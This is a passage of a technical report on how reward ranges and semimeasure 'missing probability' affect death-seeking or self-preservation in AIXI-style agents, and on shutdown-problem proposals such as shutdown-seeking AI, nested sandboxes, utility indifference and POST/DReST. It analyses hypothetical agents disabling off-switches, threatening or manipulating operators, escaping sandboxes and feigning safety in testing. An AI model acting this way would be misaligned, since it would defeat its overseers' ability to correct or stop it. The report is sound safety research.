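Theorem 5 is the equivalence mentioned earlier, between dying in this sense and entering an absorbing state with a death reward of zero. To prove it, Martin and colleagues build a second environment, μ′, from μ:

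- They add a death percept with a reward of 0.
- They give it the probability that was missing in μ.
- Once the death percept has appeared, it repeats forever.

The probabilities in μ′ sum to 1. A policy's value is the sum of all possible future rewards, each weighted by its discount and probability. Rewards that arrive before death have the same size and probability in both environments. μ′ adds only the terms for the death percept, which are all zero, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

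This weakens one premise of the anvil argument, because AIμ can take death into account without a concept of death or a model of its own hardware.

The theorem also depends on how the agent calculates value. Hutter's original formula for an infinite future counted only the rewards from histories that never end. Leike and Hutter illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a reward of, say, 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. Under the original formula, the first action has a value of 0 because its history ends, so the agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter preferred a formula that counts every reward the agent receives, and Martin and colleagues use it too.

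### The two theorems about a fatal action

The two central results concern an agent with at least one action that would certainly kill it immediately. Both start from the lemma that such an action has value zero, whatever the rewards would have been. If an action is certain to be fatal, every possible next percept has probability zero. The action's value is a sum in which every term has one of these probabilities as a factor, so the sum is zero.

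Theorem 7 states that AIμ never takes such an action if no reward is negative. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a value other than zero. The proof takes three steps:

1. The fatal action has a value of 0, by the lemma.
2. Some other action has a value that isn't 0, and since no reward is negative, its value must be positive.
3. AIμ takes an action with the highest value, which can't be the fatal one.

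If every action had a value of zero, AIμ would be indifferent among them. Martin and colleagues exclude these cases from the theorem because the agent has no real decision to make.

Theorem 8 states that AIμ takes a fatal action if every reward is negative and such an action is available. The proof runs the other way:

1. The fatal action again has a value of 0.
2. Every other action has some chance of producing another percept, which brings a negative reward, and no later reward can make up for it. Its value is therefore negative.
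3. AIμ takes the fatal action, or one of them if there are several.

The arithmetic is the same as the sign rule for ordinary agents with a death reward of zero, but the result is more surprising here because AIXI's task has no episodes. In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. Leike and Hutter say that designers can likewise rescale AIXI's rewards from any bounded range to the range from 0 to 1, provided that the environment's probabilities sum to 1. In a semimeasure, they can sum to less than 1. Shifting the rewards then changes every reward the agent can receive, but the reward associated with the missing probability remains zero.

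Hutter's standard reward range, from 0 to 1, therefore makes death the worst possible outcome for the agent, while a range from −1 to 0 makes it the best. Martin and colleagues say that the reward range sets the strength of the agent's drive for self-preservation, and suggest that designers might use this as a safety mechanism.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" describes the reward range from −1 to 0 as making the agent suicidal, but the proof of Theorem 8 requires rewards strictly below zero. If AIμ can get exactly 0 on every step forever, for example by performing its task perfectly, living is worth as much as dying and it has no reason to prefer either.

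### Death that comes later or only by chance

Both theorems apply only when death on the next step is certain and the agent knows the environment. They don't imply that an agent with positive rewards always tries to live as long as possible. In Leike and Hutter's example, no reward is negative, yet AIμ should take the reward of 1 and die on the following step, since the only alternative is a reward of 0.01 and nothing afterwards. This doesn't violate Theorem 7, because the chosen action produces one more percept before death.

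An agent with negative rewards does not always head for the nearest way to die. Suppose that the agent receives a reward of −0.01 for each step it stays where it is, and that it can reach a fatal cliff only by taking one step with a reward of −10. With γ = 0.99, staying forever has a value of −1 and going to the cliff has a value of −10. AIμ should therefore stay, although it would jump if it were already at the edge.

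In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action has a ½ chance of ending the environment before the agent receives any reward, and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The discounts on successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1.

An agent that always plays safe gets

1 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1

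An agent that always takes the risk has a ½ chance of receiving the first reward, a ¼ chance of receiving the second, and so on. Multiplying each discount by the matching chance of survival gives

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔

So AIμ plays safe. Subtracting 3 from each reward changes the safe action's reward to −2 and the risky one's to −1. Playing safe is then worth −2, and taking the risk is worth −1 × ⅓ = −⅓. AIμ now takes the risk on every step until it dies, although the difference between the two rewards is unchanged.

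A much smaller shift is enough. If the designer subtracts s from every reward, the value of the safe policy falls by s, but the value of the risky policy falls by only s/3, because the agent usually dies before it can receive the later rewards. The values are then 1 − s and (2 − s)/3, which are equal at s = 0.5.

| Subtracted from each reward | Safe and risky rewards | Always playing safe | Always taking the risk |
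|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

In the middle row, both rewards are positive, yet the agent still chooses an action that might kill it. Theorem 7 implies that it would not choose certain death, but the theorem doesn't apply when a coin toss decides whether the agent dies. When death is only a risk, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their sign, so an agent with positive rewards can accept a high chance of death if the reward for surviving is large enough.

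As with ordinary agents, the designer can undo the reversal by shifting the death reward too. Suppose the environment sends the agent a reward of −3 on every step after its death. Taking the risk is then worth −⅓ − 2 = −2⅓, compared with −2 for playing safe, so the safe policy is better by ⅓, as it was before the shift. But AIXI has no explicit death reward to adjust. Someone would have to add a death state to each of its hypotheses and choose the reward for that state.

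### What survival does to AIXI's estimate

AIμ knows exactly how dangerous each action is, whereas AIXI must estimate the danger from experience. Martin and colleagues call an environment *safe* if it has no chance of death after any history, and *risky* otherwise. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

By Theorem 9, if the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero. That estimate is the amount by which its predicted probabilities fall short of 1, and the shortfall disappears as they converge to the true probabilities, which sum to 1.

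The other two theorems are about risky environments, where AIXI's estimate can go wrong. Normalisation gives each risky environment μ a safe twin, in which the percepts have the same relative probabilities but always arrive. In the perilous environment's twin, for example, the risky action always gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent survives a step with a death risk of L, the ratio of AIXI's weight on μ to its weight on the twin is multiplied by 1 − L. By Theorem 10, this ratio can never rise.

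Suppose AIXI is in the perilous environment, where the risky action has a ½ chance of killing it each time. If it considers only this environment and its safe twin, and gives them equal weight, it first estimates the risk at ¼. If it takes the action ten times and survives, the odds against the perilous environment rise to 1,024 to 1 and its estimate falls to about 0.0005, though the true risk has not changed.

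With the original rewards of 1 and 2, always taking the risk is worth ⅔ in the perilous environment and 2 in its twin, an average of 1⅓. Playing safe is worth only 1, so AIXI takes the risk from the start, while AIμ, which knows the true environment, never does. Each time AIXI survives, it becomes more confident in taking the risk, even though doing so will probably kill it soon.

A selection effect causes this. Only the agent's death would count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. It sees only histories in which it has survived, and all of these favour the safe twin.

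Theorem 11 shows that if the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of the danger of its next action tends to zero as the history grows, whatever actions it takes. In the proof, the safe twin is also computable, so it is in AIXI's list with a positive weight. A standard bound then limits the total squared difference between AIXI's forecasts and the twin's, over an infinite future, to a finite amount that depends on the length of the twin's program, so the difference on each step must shrink to zero. This bound relies on AIXI's simplicity-based weights, so Theorem 11 doesn't extend to every agent that uses a mixture.

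A limit over an infinite future applies only to agents that keep surviving. In the perilous environment, one agent in 1,024 survives ten risky steps, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a typical agent lives long enough to become confident.

### Actions that AIXI never tries

AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a world in which one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. If AIXI has positive rewards and initially believes that the jump is probably fatal, it never jumps. The safe action carries no risk under any hypothesis that AIXI considers plausible, so surviving it provides no evidence about the cliff, and AIXI can keep believing indefinitely that a jump would kill it. It expects to live forever if it keeps taking the safe action, but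 it doesn't conclude that it can't die.

An AIXI that took risks early and survived could conclude that it is immortal, while a cautious one could continue to believe that going over the cliff would kill it. Both agents use the same formula and may be in the same environment, so the difference comes from their experience.

The reward range determines whether AIXI does better by ending its percepts or by continuing them, and whether it expects an action to end them depends on its hypotheses. An agent with negative rewards may therefore go on living even though it would do better by dying, because it no longer expects any action to kill it.

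This could happen in the perilous environment if the rewards are −1 for the safe action and −1.5 for surviving the risky one. Always taking the risk is then worth −0.5, compared with −1 for playing safe, so AIμ takes the risk until it dies. Suppose AIXI starts with equal weights on the perilous environment and its safe twin. Trying the risky action once, then playing safe if it survives, is worth −0.94, so it tries. If it survives, its weight on the perilous environment drops to ⅓, and a second try is worth −1.04, which is worse than playing safe. It therefore plays safe from then on and receives −1 per step forever. Its estimate of the chance that the risky action kills it stays at one in six, because safe steps provide no further evidence.

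The anvil problem depends on the same two factors. If AIXI expects its percepts to continue after the anvil falls, it treats the impact as another event followed by more rewards, and shifting those rewards gives it no reason to seek or avoid the anvil. If it expects them to stop, it has a reason to avoid dropping the anvil when rewards are positive and to drop it when they are negative. Before AIXI has tried the anvil, its expectation depends on its starting weights and on what it has learned from other events. The theorems therefore don't settle whether Yudkowsky's prediction or Hutter's is right.

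## Whether AIXI's missing probability means death or ignorance

The argument that AIXI with negative rewards would kill itself has three premises:

1. The probability missing from a forecast is the chance that the agent dies.
2. A history that ends in death is worth the rewards collected so far, and the time afterwards counts as zero.
3. Every reward is negative.

If all three premises hold, an action that is certain to kill the agent is worth zero and every other action is worth less. The third premise depends on the reward range, which the designer chooses. The other two are interpretations of the mathematics, and either could be wrong.

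### Whether the gaps track danger

AIμ uses the true probability of death in its environment, while AIXI has only a mixture of hypotheses. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) notes that the mixture's missing probability comes from programs that halt or enter infinite loops. AIXI includes these programs because no algorithm can filter them out, not because they were meant to represent the agent's death.

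A program can stop printing at any point, whether or not anything dangerous has happened. AIXI could also expect its machine to be destroyed without any probability going missing, because a program can predict the results of the destruction and keep printing. It might predict that a smashed camera will send black images forever, or that the world will carry on but stop responding to the agent's actions. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero if it keeps surviving, even when the true risk stays the same.

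Sterkenburg (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Solomonoff induction*. Supporters of Solomonoff induction call it universal partly because they can encode any prediction problem as a sequence of zeros and ones. They could encode the end of the universe the same way, so they wouldn't need missing probability to represent it. Martin and colleagues similarly replace the missing probability with a death percept in their proof of Theorem 5. But a percept has to include a reward, which the designer could set to a number other than zero.

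The death reading remains coherent despite these objections. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance*, prove that each semimeasure whose total probability starts at 1 matches exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences. The missing probability at any point is then the chance that the sequence ends there. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describe the same construction. The construction shows that missing probability can represent an ending, but not that the endings in AIXI's hypotheses tend to coincide with the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for that further claim.

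### Why an ending counts as zero

Even if missing probability means death, someone has to decide what value to assign to death. Leike and Hutter chose the formula that counts the rewards received before an ending, though they were mainly interested in computability. Under Hutter's original formula, which counts only histories that never end, some versions of AIXI with an infinite future cannot be approximated, even if the agent only has to be nearly optimal. Under the newer formula, a nearly optimal agent can be approximated. Leike and Hutter declined to debate whether it is reasonable to assume that environments end.

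The original formula also produces the reversal. In the perilous environment, the safe action gives 1, and the risky action gives 2 but has a ½ chance of ending everything first. An agent that always takes the risk has no chance of surviving forever, so the original formula gives that policy a value of 0, which is worse than the 1 for playing safe. After the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the risky policy is still worth 0, but playing safe is worth −2, so the risky policy is better.

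### A set of possible forecasts

Wyeth and Hutter propose that a program that stops printing has only stopped predicting. The world goes on, but the program no longer provides any information about it. On this reading, the missing probability measures the agent's ignorance.

Suppose a weather forecast gives rain a probability of 0.5 and dry weather 0.3, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. Completing the forecast could give rain any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The set of all such completions is called a *credal set*, a term from the theory of imprecise probability. AIXI's credal set consists of ordinary probability distributions over endless histories. Each distribution gives every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Where the semimeasure leaves probability unassigned after some history, the distribution can spread it over any continuations of that history.

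An agent with a set of forecasts needs a rule for turning them into a single value. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, which here equals the expected value under the worst distribution in the set. If a picnic is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, its expected value lies between 3 and 5, so the Choquet integral is 3. For a quantity f that is never negative, the definition is

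∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability under the semimeasure ν that f is at least b. For the picnic, this is 0.3 for every b between 0 and 10, so the area is 3. The agent then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

### Where the two readings agree

If no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the return equals AIXI's standard value. The worst possible continuation where probability is missing is then a reward of 0 on every later step, which adds nothing to the rewards already collected. An absorbing death state with a reward of zero gives the same total, so an agent that treats the missing probability as death makes the same choices as one that assumes the worst continuation.

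With negative rewards, the standard and Choquet values can differ. Suppose the rewards range from −1 to 0 and the discounts add up to 1. If an action is certain to produce no further percept, its standard value is 0, the highest possible, but its Choquet value is −1, the lowest possible, because the worst continuation gives −1 on every step. An agent that maximizes Choquet value therefore never strictly prefers a fatal action, and Theorem 8 no longer applies.

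The choice of reading also affects how a computer can approximate the value. As the computer runs the hypotheses longer, it finds more of the percepts they predict. The Choquet estimate treats any percept not yet found as the worst case, so finding more percepts can only raise it. The same is true of the standard value when rewards are non-negative and include zero. With negative rewards, the standard estimate can generally fall, because each newly found percept can add a loss to a sum that started at zero.

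Wyeth and Hutter don't claim much for this advantage. Leike and Hutter's approximation of a nearly optimal AIXI needs only estimates that eventually converge, even if they rise and fall first. But estimates that only rise can help prove that AIXItl, the computable variant, approaches the ideal agent.

### Reward shifts under the Choquet value

*Value Under Ignorance* doesn't consider reward shifts, so this report derives their effect from the paper's definitions. Suppose again that the discounts add up to 1. Adding c to every reward then adds c to the return of every endless history. Each distribution in the credal set covers only endless histories, and its probabilities sum to 1, so its expected return also rises by c. The lowest expected return in the set, which is the policy's Choquet value, therefore rises by c too. Since this holds for every policy, a reward shift can't change any choice.

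The perilous environment provides a check. Its possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a gap gives 1 on every step and is worth 1. Let V be the Choquet value of always taking the risk. Half the time the agent gets this worst continuation. The other half, it gets a reward of 2, which the discount of ½ reduces to 1, and then faces the same situation at half the weight:

V = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + ½V), so V = 4/3

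Playing safe is worth 1, so the agent takes the risk. After the designer subtracts 3, the rewards are −2 and −1, and the worst continuation is worth −2:

V = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−½ + ½V), so V = −5/3

Playing safe is now worth −2. Both values have fallen by exactly 3, and the agent still takes the risk.

| Rule | Safe, original rewards | Risky, original rewards | Safe, after subtracting 3 | Risky, after subtracting 3 |
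|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Choquet value | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Choquet value, if 0 is also on the original list of rewards | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |

The choice no longer depends on the shift, but that doesn't make the agent safe. If the missing probability means death, an agent that uses the Choquet value with the original rewards takes a risk that the standard agent avoids, and it survives only one risky action on average.

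The last row of the table shows another weakness, which is that a reward the agent will never receive can change its decision. Suppose the designer puts 0 on the list of possible rewards, although the perilous environment never gives it. The worst continuation after a gap is now 0 forever, so the value of taking the risk falls to 2/3 and the agent plays safe. The Choquet value in effect sets the death reward to the lowest reward on the list, and that lowest reward moves with all the others when the designer adds a constant. That is why the −7/3 matches the earlier calculation with an explicit death reward of −3.

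### Scaling the forecast up to 1

Ray Solomonoff's own remedy for the missing probability was normalisation, which divides the probability of each possible next percept by the total for all of them:

ν_norm(e | history) = ν(e | history) / (sum of ν over all possible next percepts)

In the earlier example with three programs, the predicted probability of a second 0 rises from ⅔ to 1, so the silent program no longer affects it.

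An agent that uses normalised forecasts always expects another percept, so it can't anticipate an ending. Adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't make the agent seek or avoid an ending. In the perilous environment, the agent expects a reward of 2 from every risky action, so taking the risk looks twice as good as playing safe. It can still expect a broken camera or an endless run of zero rewards, since both still produce percepts.

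The formula is undefined when death is certain, because it divides zero by zero. This is a problem for AIμ at the edge of a cliff, but not for AIXI, because every percept always has positive probability under some hypothesis in its mixture.

Normalisation doesn't make predictions worse. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that it never lowers the probability of any sequence, so the standard guarantee of accurate prediction still holds. It can even help when only some of the bits in a sequence follow a pattern, because the normalised method can learn to predict those bits in cases where the original fails. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* calls Solomonoff's version of normalisation the most attractive, but there are others, such as normalising each hypothesis separately before mixing them, which can give different forecasts.

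The main objection to normalising is that a computer can't approximate the normalised probabilities from below. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that this makes it harder to defend the method as an ideal that real computers can approach. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts the weaker kind of approximation, in which estimates can go up and down, wouldn't mix all the distributions that computers can approximate that way.

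This objection matters less for choosing actions, because an agent needs the probability of the next percept given its history. Leike and Hutter's results for Solomonoff's method show that these probabilities can only be approximated in the weaker sense, even without normalisation.

### Choosing the value of an ending

A designer can accept the death reading without assuming that the time after death is worth zero. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to maximise the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every finite or infinite history. The standard agent is the special case in which a finite history is worth the sum of its discounted rewards.

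After subtracting 3 from the rewards in the perilous environment, the designer could undo the reversal by counting every step after an ending as −3. A utility function can also depend on how the history ended, giving a high value to a finished task and a low one to an accident, which a single death reward can't do.

This makes the agent an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Adding a constant to the utility of every history, including the finite ones, therefore doesn't change its choices, although adding a constant to every reward still can.

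The theory requires the designer's utility function to be *continuous*, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make almost no difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, there is no discounting, and the agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. Acting one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

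The same condition rules out a fixed penalty of 10 for dying. A history that ended after a billion steps would still be worth 10 less than the same history continued forever. The penalty has to shrink towards zero for later deaths, as it does with discounting.

Choosing these utilities freely can also make the agent's value harder to approximate. A program that seems to have stopped printing may print again, which lowers the estimated chance that the history ends at that point. If the designer gave that ending a high utility, the estimated value can fall.

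### Doubts about the ignorance reading

Wyeth and Hutter also criticise their own alternative, because an agent that doesn't know what comes next has no obvious reason to assume the worst. They suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical justification. However, the invariance to reward shifts doesn't depend on pessimism. An agent that assumed the best would value the risky policy at 2 with the original rewards and at −1 after subtracting 3, so the policy's value would also shift by exactly that constant.

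*Take over my project*, a post inviting researchers to continue work in this area, mentions a result that might support pessimism. If inputs come from Solomonoff's universal distribution, an algorithm's average performance is about as bad as its worst-case performance. But that result is about how algorithms perform on such inputs, not what happens after a hypothesis stops predicting.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth says that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth also describes the paper as early work without complete proofs, and advises most readers to wait for a fuller journal version.

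Sterkenburg mentions both Martin and colleagues' interpretation and Wyeth and Hutter's, but regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity for a universal mixture that a computer can approximate from below. Sterkenburg doubts that this is worth much in practice, because anyone using the approximation has to stop it at some point and act on the result. If a computer program decides when to stop, the resulting forecasts are computable and therefore no longer universal. Someone who gives up on computability could instead mix only the computable distributions whose probabilities sum to 1, which would leave no missing probability to interpret.

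## Agents designed to prefer an ending or to be neutral about it

An agent that expects more reward from continuing than from stopping has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and its operators switch it off with probability 0.01 on each step. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Disabling the switch would raise that to 100, so the agent would benefit from disabling it even if doing so brought an immediate penalty of 49. If the reward is −1 per step, the switch raises the expected return from −100 to about −50, which gives the agent a reason to protect the switch or to get someone to use it.

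*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the agent designers want as one that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give up something to do so. Some researchers have responded by proposing agents that prefer to end, and others by trying to remove any preference about ending.

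### Negative rewards as a tripwire

A *tripwire* is a mechanism that shuts an AI down when it meets some condition, such as gaining access to the internet. Existing proposals require designers to specify the condition in advance, and Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition would remain effective against a sufficiently intelligent agent. They tentatively suggest negative rewards instead. By Theorem 8, AIμ with negative rewards takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. Such an agent would keep working until it became competent enough to destroy itself, and would then do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to detect that competence, because the agent would have its own incentive to end itself.

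The theorem does not fully support the proposal, because it assumes that a fatal action is available, whereas the tripwire is meant for an agent that has to find or create one. At −1 per step with γ = 0.99, an exit 50 steps away cuts the agent's discounted loss from 100 to 39.5. The agent therefore has a reason to work towards that exit, and it might do serious harm in those 50 steps. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

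An exit that is too easy to reach causes the opposite problem, as with the robot that learned to overload its motors. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the agent in its Theorem 8 as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its tasks.

### An AI whose only goal is shutdown

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea into a fuller proposal. Their argument has three main premises:

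1. Designers can train an AI to have shutdown as its only final goal.
2. An AI with this goal has little reason to do harm once it can shut down.
3. Designers can arrange its surroundings so that it can shut down only by doing useful work or by using a dangerous capability.

If all three are true, a weak AI works in exchange for its own shutdown, and an AI that becomes dangerous shuts itself down. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and those worried about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website. In either case, the operators would also offer to shut the AI down when it finishes its tasks.

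Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the AI a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues only if it can't shut down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it and reach a fast, reliable shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. If designers fear that the AI could manipulate people, they can add puzzles about human thinking that open the inner sandbox when solved. These puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person, or the AI may try manipulating someone first.

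### Whether training can instil the goal

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below a threshold, or put a shutdown button in the training environment and give a large reward for each press.

The AI might learn to value pressing the button rather than being shut down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards might avoid this, because the agent then benefits from the rewards ending. Conitzer would instead define the goal as pressing the button and thereby shutting down. This also excludes other routes to shutdown, such as blowing up the world.

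*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the goal of shutting down could go wrong. Steps towards shutdown are useful to an agent whose goal is to shut down. If the agent treats those steps as rewarding in themselves, it may stay on to keep taking them, as the simulated bicycle kept circling to collect its progress reward.

An AI could also misunderstand what has to end. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that regards every copy of itself as the same individual and so might try to destroy the world to make sure none survives. Their proposal also doesn't solve some problems they acknowledge: training could instil the wrong goal, and an AI could later change its goal or pretend to be safe during testing.

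### Whether the goal makes harm unnecessary

Many goals give an AI a reason to keep acting after it has succeeded. Suppose an AI maximises the probability that it has made at least 1,000 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it can still raise the probability slightly by counting them again or making more. Goldstein and Robinson call this *entrenchment*. An AI that has shut down can't entrench. It also can't mistakenly believe that it has shut down, because an AI must be running to believe anything.

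An AI that seeks shutdown could still try to disempower people first, as a precaution, if a failed attempt might cost it its only chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might stop it, so simply attempting shutdown is safer for the AI. This reply depends on the AI being weak enough for people to stop, so it is least reassuring about the most capable systems.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that an AI designed to prefer shutdown might do serious harm to ensure that nobody can turn it back on. Suppose the AI can shut down now, but there is an even chance that people will restart it 100 steps later and keep it running forever at a reward of −1 per step. With γ = 0.99, shutting down now is worth about −18, instead of the 0 it would be worth with no chance of a restart. The AI would do better to stay on for up to 20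 more steps if that let it rule out a restart.

This incentive disappears if nothing after the first shutdown counts towards the AI's return, as with the usual termination flag. The designer therefore has to give the AI a goal of shutting down once and make it disregard what happens later. Goldstein and Robinson instead distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An AI that wants a temporary shutdown might set up defences for the time it is off, especially if it has other goals to return to. They expect an AI that wants a permanent shutdown to do less of this, but a restart would frustrate its goal.

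Conitzer notes that an AI whose goal is shutdown might expect similar AIs elsewhere to make the same choice as it does. Under some theories of rational choice, it should then help the others shut down before pressing its own button, because helping them is evidence that they will help it. To avoid this, Conitzer suggests defining the goal as shutdown without help from other AIs.

### Whether the surroundings can keep it useful

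An AI that wants people to shut it down could do what they ask, or it could behave so badly that they switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* and rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people. If a task takes 50 steps at −1 each, with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing it gives a return of −39.5. If operators shut the agent down within five steps of a threat, threatening them gives −4.9 at worst.

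Goldstein and Robinson propose responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown. Operators would cut the AI's computing power until it is too weak to manipulate anyone, but leave it running for a while before shutting it down. In the example, the delay would have to last more than 45 steps for working to be the AI's better choice. Operators must also be able to carry out the slow shutdown, and they may not have time if the AI can cause enough damage.

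They also argue that failures are informative. If the AI produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can shut it down, change its surroundings and start again. If it shuts down before doing any work, the designers learn that its surroundings were too easy to escape. This is a good reply when the first failure is harmless, but not when the AI's quickest way to provoke a shutdown is to cause a catastrophe.

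Conitzer is less confident that people would learn the right lesson. After each shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, until the AI has dangerous abilities but still can't reach the button. A shutdown could also cause trouble if society had come to depend on an AI that worked for years before finding its way out.

A company may also abandon the method if it makes AI much less useful. To avoid this loss of usefulness, Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process, then building products with other goals, though these products would have no tripwire.

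### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard who holds a detonator and is ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it has no reason to do either.

Soares and colleagues developed the idea for a shutdown button. The agent uses one utility function for its normal work and switches to another, which values shutdown, when someone presses the button. A correction keeps the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses it. For example, if continuing is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0, the correction adds 100 after a press.

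A constant terminal reward can't make an agent indifferent to shutdown in every situation. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 for shutting down makes an agent indifferent if it can earn 1 per step by continuing, but it should resist shutdown if it can earn 2 and seek it if it can earn only 0.5. To keep the agent indifferent, the shutdown reward has to match the value of continuing exactly. Goldstein and Robinson think this would be considerably harder to train than a simple reward for shutting down.

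An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires an agent that has an incentive to keep the button working but none to cause or prevent its use. Suppose the wire to the button breaks, and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.5. The agent gets 100 whether or not anyone presses a working button, and it also gets 100 if the wire stays broken, so the repair would only lower its utility to 99.5. Thornley and colleagues, citing Soares and colleagues, say that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and so has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

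### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley and colleagues want agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a whole run up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers three coins to two if both runs last eight steps, but has no preference between two coins in four steps and three coins in eight. If it were indifferent between those two runs, a small improvement to either would create a preference. Under POST, raising the three coins to four doesn't create one.

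Under a behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) makes an agent's preferences incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them. The theorems that predict interference with the shutdown button assume complete preferences and therefore don't apply.

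Thornley and colleagues say that choosing at random whether to delay shutdown is less dangerous than it sounds, because an agent in the real world rarely controls the length of its run exactly. Its actions change the probabilities of different lengths, and they argue that a POST agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to change those probabilities. Doing so would be like letting a coin decide between two options and then paying to bias the coin.

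The argument leads to a rule in which an agent compares its results separately for each length. In this example, the agent can spend 1 point to make a long run more likely:

| | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Chance of a long run | Score if long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% | 10 | 50% | 20 | 15 |
| Influence shutdown | 10% | 9 | 90% | 19 | 18 |

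An agent that maximises its expected score gives up the point, but a neutral agent keeps it, because giving it up would leave the agent worse off whether the run is short or long.

Neutrality only removes reasons for resistance that depend on the length of the run. If disabling the switch would also raise both scores by 1, a neutral agent would disable it. Thornley and colleagues therefore assume that resisting shutdown always takes resources the agent could have used for its task. This is plausible when resistance takes time and effort, but less so when it is a side effect of useful work. POST also doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents if doing so helps at every length. In a reply to a reader, one of the proposal's defenders argues that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

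### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues train this pattern with *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays the same small task many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c gives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward of 1.

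Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coin for the length it chooses. Its rewards in the first four rounds are:

| Round | Always long | Long, short, long, short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

Alternating earns more than always choosing the long run, but the agent can't alternate because it can't observe which round it is in. The best it can do is choose each length with probability ½, which gives an average total of 4.01. Over 64 rounds, this policy averages 66.9, compared with 18.8 for always choosing the long run. The agent also gets less reward if it collects a worse coin than it could have at the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for DReST chooses each length with equal probability and does as well as possible at each.

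### Tests in grids and with language models

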